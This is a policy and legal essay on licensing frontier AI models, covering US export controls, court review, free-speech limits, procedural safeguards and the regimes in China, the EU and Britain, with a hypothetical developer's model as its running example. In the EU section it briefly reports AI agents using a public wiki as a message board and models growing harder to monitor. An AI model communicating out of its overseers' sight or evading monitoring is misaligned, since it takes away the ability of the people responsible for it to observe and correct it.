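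Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive civilian technology. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. According to HEAL Security, he cited a provision for interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", and a regulation about items that foreign military-intelligence services might use. The department imposes such requirements through private "is informed" letters, each sent to a single company. It had often sent them for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, knew of no earlier case in which the US government had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

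Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned whether the law allowed this. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process they understood the Act to require. They also asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

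Marlpit's lawyers would probably also object that if M1 runs as an online service, foreign customers receive its answers but never its weights. In guidance from 2009 and 2011, the Commerce Department treated online access to computing power as a service, which its rules did not generally control as an export. The regulations also exclude most software that its owner has already published, so the power is weak against a published open-weight model.

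Emergency powers also have limits. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block many transactions with foreigners. But Congress exempted "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not let the president impose tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and to give it information. Neither law sets up a system for approving AI models.

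### How courts review such decisions

The Supreme Court has ended judges' deference to federal agencies on unclear statutes. Since 2022, it has also often required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. An agency that used a vague consumer-protection law to require a licence for M1 would probably lose in court.

Export controls are largely exempt from this scrutiny because Congress excluded decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge agencies for acting arbitrarily. Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. Claims that an official exceeded his powers rarely succeed where the usual review is unavailable, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass".

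A constitutional claim might have a better chance. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A court might give Marlpit the same right if officials shut down M1, though judges have traditionally allowed the government more freedom over exports than over property at home.

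No court decided these questions in June. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, did sue, but the controls ended about a week after the first reports of its lawsuit. A letter in force for 18 days can do considerable damage before a judge reviews it. Courts generally don't rule on a dispute that is over, although they make an exception for short-lived actions that the government is likely to repeat.

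### Whether models are speech

The First Amendment would limit officials much more if releasing a model counted as speech. Courts are especially hostile to laws that require people to get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to enforce a refusal and bear the burden of proof. Under those rules, officials could not simply have told Anthropic to apply for a licence and wait.

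The best precedent for treating weights as speech is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to the government's old controls on encryption software. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to weights, because nobody can read a trillion of them to learn what Marlpit thinks. In 2001 another appeals court held that the government may regulate what code does, as long as it does not restrict much more speech than necessary. On this basis, a rule about M1's ability to hack hospitals would be easier to defend than one about the political opinions in its output.

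A user's conversation with M1 looks much more like speech than a file of numbers does, so outputs raise a separate question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. Users may still have a right to receive those answers. But in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because Congress feared what China could do with Americans' data. National security is therefore likely to justify some limits on models even if they are speech.

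Officials have the least legal protection when they use a licence to punish criticism or control opinions. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf. If an official told Marlpit that she would approve M1 once it gave friendlier answers about the president, Marlpit would have a strong case. But it would have to prove the conversation took place, and be willing to sue the official who would review its next model.

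### Procedural safeguards

Most of the critics want Congress to give officials a clear emergency power and limit it with required procedures. Conner proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a congressional override. Spencer Fane's lawyers want public rules based on a statute. The table applies five common proposals to the events of June.

| Safeguard | What it could have changed | Main drawback |
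|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic would have known what sort of jailbreak could lead to a shutdown | Developers may prepare only for the dangers on the list |
| Deadlines | OpenAI would have known when its limited release would end | Officials may refuse whatever they can't finish checking |
| Written reasons | Anthropic could have answered the evidence point by point | Some evidence is secret |
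| Judicial review | A judge could have asked why the order covered only two models | Judges lack technical knowledge and often defer on security |
| Expiry | The controls would have lapsed unless Lutnick renewed them | Officials can renew an order out of habit |

These safeguards need not slow an emergency order. Suppose the official shuts down M1 on a Friday evening after a warning like Amazon's. M1 would go offline that evening, as Fable did, but the law could require her to send Marlpit a written explanation by Sunday, with any secret evidence in a separate part that only Marlpit's security-cleared lawyers may see. A judge with access to the whole file could hear both sides within a week. The order would lapse after 14 days unless she showed that the danger remained, and each renewal would need new evidence.

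Favouritism would be harder if the official had to try the same jailbreak on other leading models before extending an order, and report the results to the court. If three rivals failed in the same way, she would have to restrict them too or explain why she was treating them differently. The work would take her staff a few days, and the requirement would have addressed the most serious complaint about the June letter.

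Procedural rules do much less to limit informal requests. OpenAI, for example, received no order that a judge could review. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a model and to publish it after, say, 90 days. Companies might still agree to unrecorded requests by telephone, so the law would probably need to make them keep records too.

### Who should hold the power

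Governments have used licences against their critics before. In September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Nixon said privately that the paper would have "damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Groups that included some of his associates soon challenged the licences of its two Florida stations. The *Post* kept both after a long and expensive fight before an independent commission that had to hold hearings. An AI company would have had less protection under the informal system of 2026.

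Control over frontier models could be more valuable to a president than control over television stations. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democrats, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while delaying its competitor. He gives no evidence that either has happened. But AI executives and investors were among the largest donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI still had to limit GPT-5.6, so the money evidently did not buy it an exemption, but any approval for a donor looks suspicious when officials give no reasons.

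Leaving the decision to companies has its own dangers. When Anthropic chose its partners for Mythos, it gave some businesses a head start in defending themselves, and those it left out had nobody to appeal to. A company that developed a much more capable model could keep it for its own use or sell it to whichever politician it preferred.

In some respects, a company's power is easier to check than a government's. Rivals can offer customers an alternative, and courts and regulators are independent of the company. A government that licenses models can refuse licenses to all the rivals at once, and it also controls the police and prosecutors who are supposed to restrain abuses. But a company that gets far enough ahead will have no rivals, and officials with no power over it can only ask it to behave well. The sensible response to both dangers is to divide the power. Congress would set the grounds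 for refusing a license, an agency would apply them, and a court could overrule the agency. A company could sue without losing its place in the queue for a license.

People who opposed licensing in 2023 feared that a statute would give officials too much control over AI. In 2026, officials took control without a statute, through an export letter and a series of requests, and faced few of the restraints that a licensing law would normally contain. A law such as the MONITOR Act would give them more formal authority, but its effect on their discretion would depend on its grounds for refusal, deadlines and provisions for appeal.

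## Whether a national licence can hold across borders

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law and the official refuses to let Marlpit release M1. Her decision doesn't bind developers in Shanghai or Paris. If one of them releases an equally capable model six months later, hospitals will face the same danger and Marlpit will have lost its customers.

### Four ways round a refusal

A foreign developer could train a similar model itself. The official could stop the developer from selling access in the United States, but criminals could still use the model from abroad.

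If that developer published its weights, Americans could download them too. Congress could make possessing them a crime, but the police would have to search people's computers for the files. Speaking as Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026) said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island".

Someone could also steal M1's weights while the official was considering the application. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company then had security that was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone foreign intelligence agencies. A training licence could reduce this risk by requiring better security before training begins.

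Finally, a company can rent chips in another country and use them to train a model over the internet. Under the Commerce Department's old guidance, US export rules did not generally cover such rentals. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress could require these reports, though foreign cloud companies could ignore the requirement.

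### How long a refusal would matter

Judging by computing power, the United States seems to have a long lead over China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7 per cent of the American site's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

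A training run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for four months would take the Horinger site

4 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 57 months

or nearly five years. But if the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, Horinger could match the original run in four months after

ln(1 ÷ 0.07) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.4 years.

The American lead looks much shorter when measured by the models themselves. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by only some months. A Chinese developer can link several sites, rent chips abroad or train on the outputs of American models, so the size of one data centre is a poor guide to when the developer will catch up. Computing capacity matters more for how many copies of a model a country can run and whether it can develop abilities that require a much larger training run.

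Refusing a licence might have a longer effect if foreign developers depend on American models. Suppose a rival is six months behind M1. If it works independently, keeping M1 off the market for a year delays public access to M1's abilities by only six months. If it needs M1's outputs to train its own model, it can't start copying until Marlpit releases M1 or someone leaks it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a rival's progress depends on copying, so an official should not count on a delay of more than a few months.

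### China's filing system

Other governments could extend that period by controlling their own developers. China already requires something close to a licence for public AI services. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities before launching it. Regulators had already combined filing with security assessments in their 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun.

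By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services in China, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on models already filed. At the end of 2025, there were 748 filed services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The number of filed services therefore grew by about 50 a month in 2026, compared with 37 a month in 2025.

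In practice, a provider can't lawfully launch such a service until the authorities accept its filing. China therefore shows that a government can check dozens of AI services a month without stopping its developers from competing. But much of the assessment concerns political content and other forbidden speech, which is easier to check with a standard list of questions than hacking ability is. The measures also exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company could train a model like M1 and use it privately without filing anything under them.

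### What the EU has done with its powers

The European Commission can act against a model after its release, including one from a company outside the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand information, order changes and impose fines. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before giving such an order, the Commission usually holds a formal dialogue with the company and can make any commitments the company offers binding. It can fine a company for giving misleading answers, refusing access or breaking the main rules.

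The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received them, and Cornelißen reports that most had not already been talking to the office informally.

In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The European Commission said the company had filed an incident report. EU law requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but a Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. On 11 September he said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

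*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By then the Commission had not announced an order to restrict or recall any model.

The EU therefore has the power to stop a model, but it relies heavily on what companies report. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy groups asked the EU to develop its own ways to check developers' claims about their computing power and test results.

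### Britain's unsettled law

The British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models but had not done so by 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In October 2026 Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The same month, the government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

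In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps include no legal right to examine models, no power to stop them, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he feared such a law would make Britain lose access to the most advanced models. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. It is unclear how Reynolds's position fits with the October clause.

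| Government | Before a public release | After release | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and filing for many public services | Regulators can act against services that break the rules | 1,245 services filed by 31 October |
| EU | Duties to notify the Commission and assess risks, but no approval | Power to demand information, test, restrict, recall and fine | Requests for information, but no announced recall |
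| UK | No legal duty to submit a frontier model for testing | No specific power to stop a frontier model | Voluntary testing by AISI |

M1 could be trained without approval from any of these governments. A US licensing requirement for large training runs would be stricter than any rule in the table.

### Advanced chips

A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can influence training runs outside its territory. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes have six to 59 manufacturers each. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

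The small size of the Horinger site is some evidence that a chip shortage is holding China back, though Epoch's comparison doesn't separate the effect of export controls from Huawei's manufacturing problems. The US has also wavered on those controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Each sale makes it easier for a Chinese developer to train a model that an American official has refused to license.

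Chip controls can also make an international agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to share chips among themselves and tighten exports to rivals. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that this plan serves American strategy and Anthropic's business as well as safety. If Chinese officials see chip controls as a way to keep China behind, they have little reason to accept licensing rules from the countries imposing those controls.

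### Conditions on market access

A government can also bar a foreign company from selling a model until it meets local rules. Whether the company complies depends partly on the size of the market. Suppose, using invented figures, that meeting the EU's rules would cost Marlpit $500 million, including the cost of delay, and that meeting separate British rules would cost the same. If Marlpit's profit before these costs would be $2 billion in the EU and $300 million in Britain, it would comply in the EU but leave Britain. Reynolds therefore has more reason to worry than the Commission does. Britain could make compliance much less expensive by accepting the EU's test results.

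Companies have withheld models over regulation before. In 2024 Meta kept some open-weight models that could interpret images out of the EU, citing the unpredictability of European rules. But the largest American developers still sell there, and by September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Restricting market access protects customers better than it protects bystanders. The Commission could take M1 off the European market, but someone in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital. A ban would reduce that danger only if the lost sales led Marlpit to make M1 safer everywhere.

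### Certification on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The agency doesn't license reactors, but countries that have signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may export certain nuclear materials and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA will inspect the material.

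Belfield proposes a similar arrangement for AI. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier training, and countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. If Brazil wanted a large data centre, for example, it would first have to require risk assessments before large training runs and let the agency check how well it enforced them. Every chip would have an identification number in a registry, and auditors would visit data centres at random to check that the chips were still there. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, to give countries another reason to join.

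An arrangement like this could deal with rented computing, because every country with a large data centre would have to supervise it. It would constrain the United States, which is home to the leading chip designers, and China, which makes its own chips, less effectively. Neither would lose as much as Brazil would if the agency refused certification. Inspectors also cannot count copies of a model's weights the way they can count chips.

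Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of computation. Better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken the plan. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. Even the nuclear system can fail to stop a determined government. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later.

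### Would licensing hand the lead to China?

Opponents of licensing argue that if American companies have to wait for permission while Chinese companies don't, the most powerful models will eventually come from China. American officials would then have no control over them, and China might gain a military advantage. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, even Amodei, who wants slower progress, thinks democracies can slow down only so far because they need to keep a lead over China.

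How much of its lead a country loses to licensing depends on which activity has to wait. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, each generation of models takes a year, and every review takes three months. If the official reviews only finished models, Marlpit can train the next model while it waits. Each release comes three months late, but the lead shrinks by three months only once. If Marlpit needs permission before every training run and can do nothing useful in the meantime, each generation takes 15 months. The lead then shrinks by three months with each generation and is gone after three. A government could avoid much of this loss by letting Marlpit apply early for its next training licence.

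Supporters of licensing also reply that speed doesn't help a country that can't protect its models. If Chinese spies can copy M1, American research benefits China too. They add that a country would gain nothing by being the first to build an AI system nobody can control. This won't persuade opponents who think such a system is unlikely, and those who think it likely may still expect China to build it.

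Rival countries can sometimes agree to limit themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. An AI model is much easier to hide than a missile, but the data centre that trains it is not, so inspectors could visit data centres instead.

The competition objection is strong against a licence that delays every training run by an unpredictable amount, but much weaker against a short review before release, particularly if Marlpit is allowed to keep using M1 for its own research during the review. That exception, however, would not address the dangers of internal use.

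### What American control meant abroad

The export controls that took Anthropic's two best models offline in June 2026 also cut off people outside the United States, who had no vote on the controls. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer questioned whether businesses abroad could rely on American models that might disappear after a sudden change of policy.

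Cornelißen advised German project managers to treat losing access to a model in the EU as a separate risk, and to rehearse switching to another supplier or to a model on their own computers. In India, Reddy argued in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that American control over early access raised questions about "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to use and govern AI without depending on another.

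Foreign governments also depend on American companies for testing. Constantin reports that British officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. A government in that position may avoid rules that would protect its own citizens.

An American licence could become less effective if customers abroad think they may lose access to American models at any time. Open-weight models would become more attractive to them, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. The developers of those models, many of them Chinese, would gain users, and American officials would control a smaller share of the world's AI. Advance notice and clear grounds for refusal would give customers less reason to switch.

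### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). If Marlpit signed, it could decide that outside testing of M1 was not appropriate and release M1 without it. The call also sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

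Al Jazeera (November 2026), in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He has no power to make any government take part. A treaty could bind the governments that ratified it, but they would first have to agree on what to limit and who would check compliance.

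Several governments want to continue these talks. Britain plans to make AI a central subject of its G20 presidency in 2027, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that EU leaders hope the Democrats' victories in the November elections will make the United States more willing to negotiate. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, but that it would take time.
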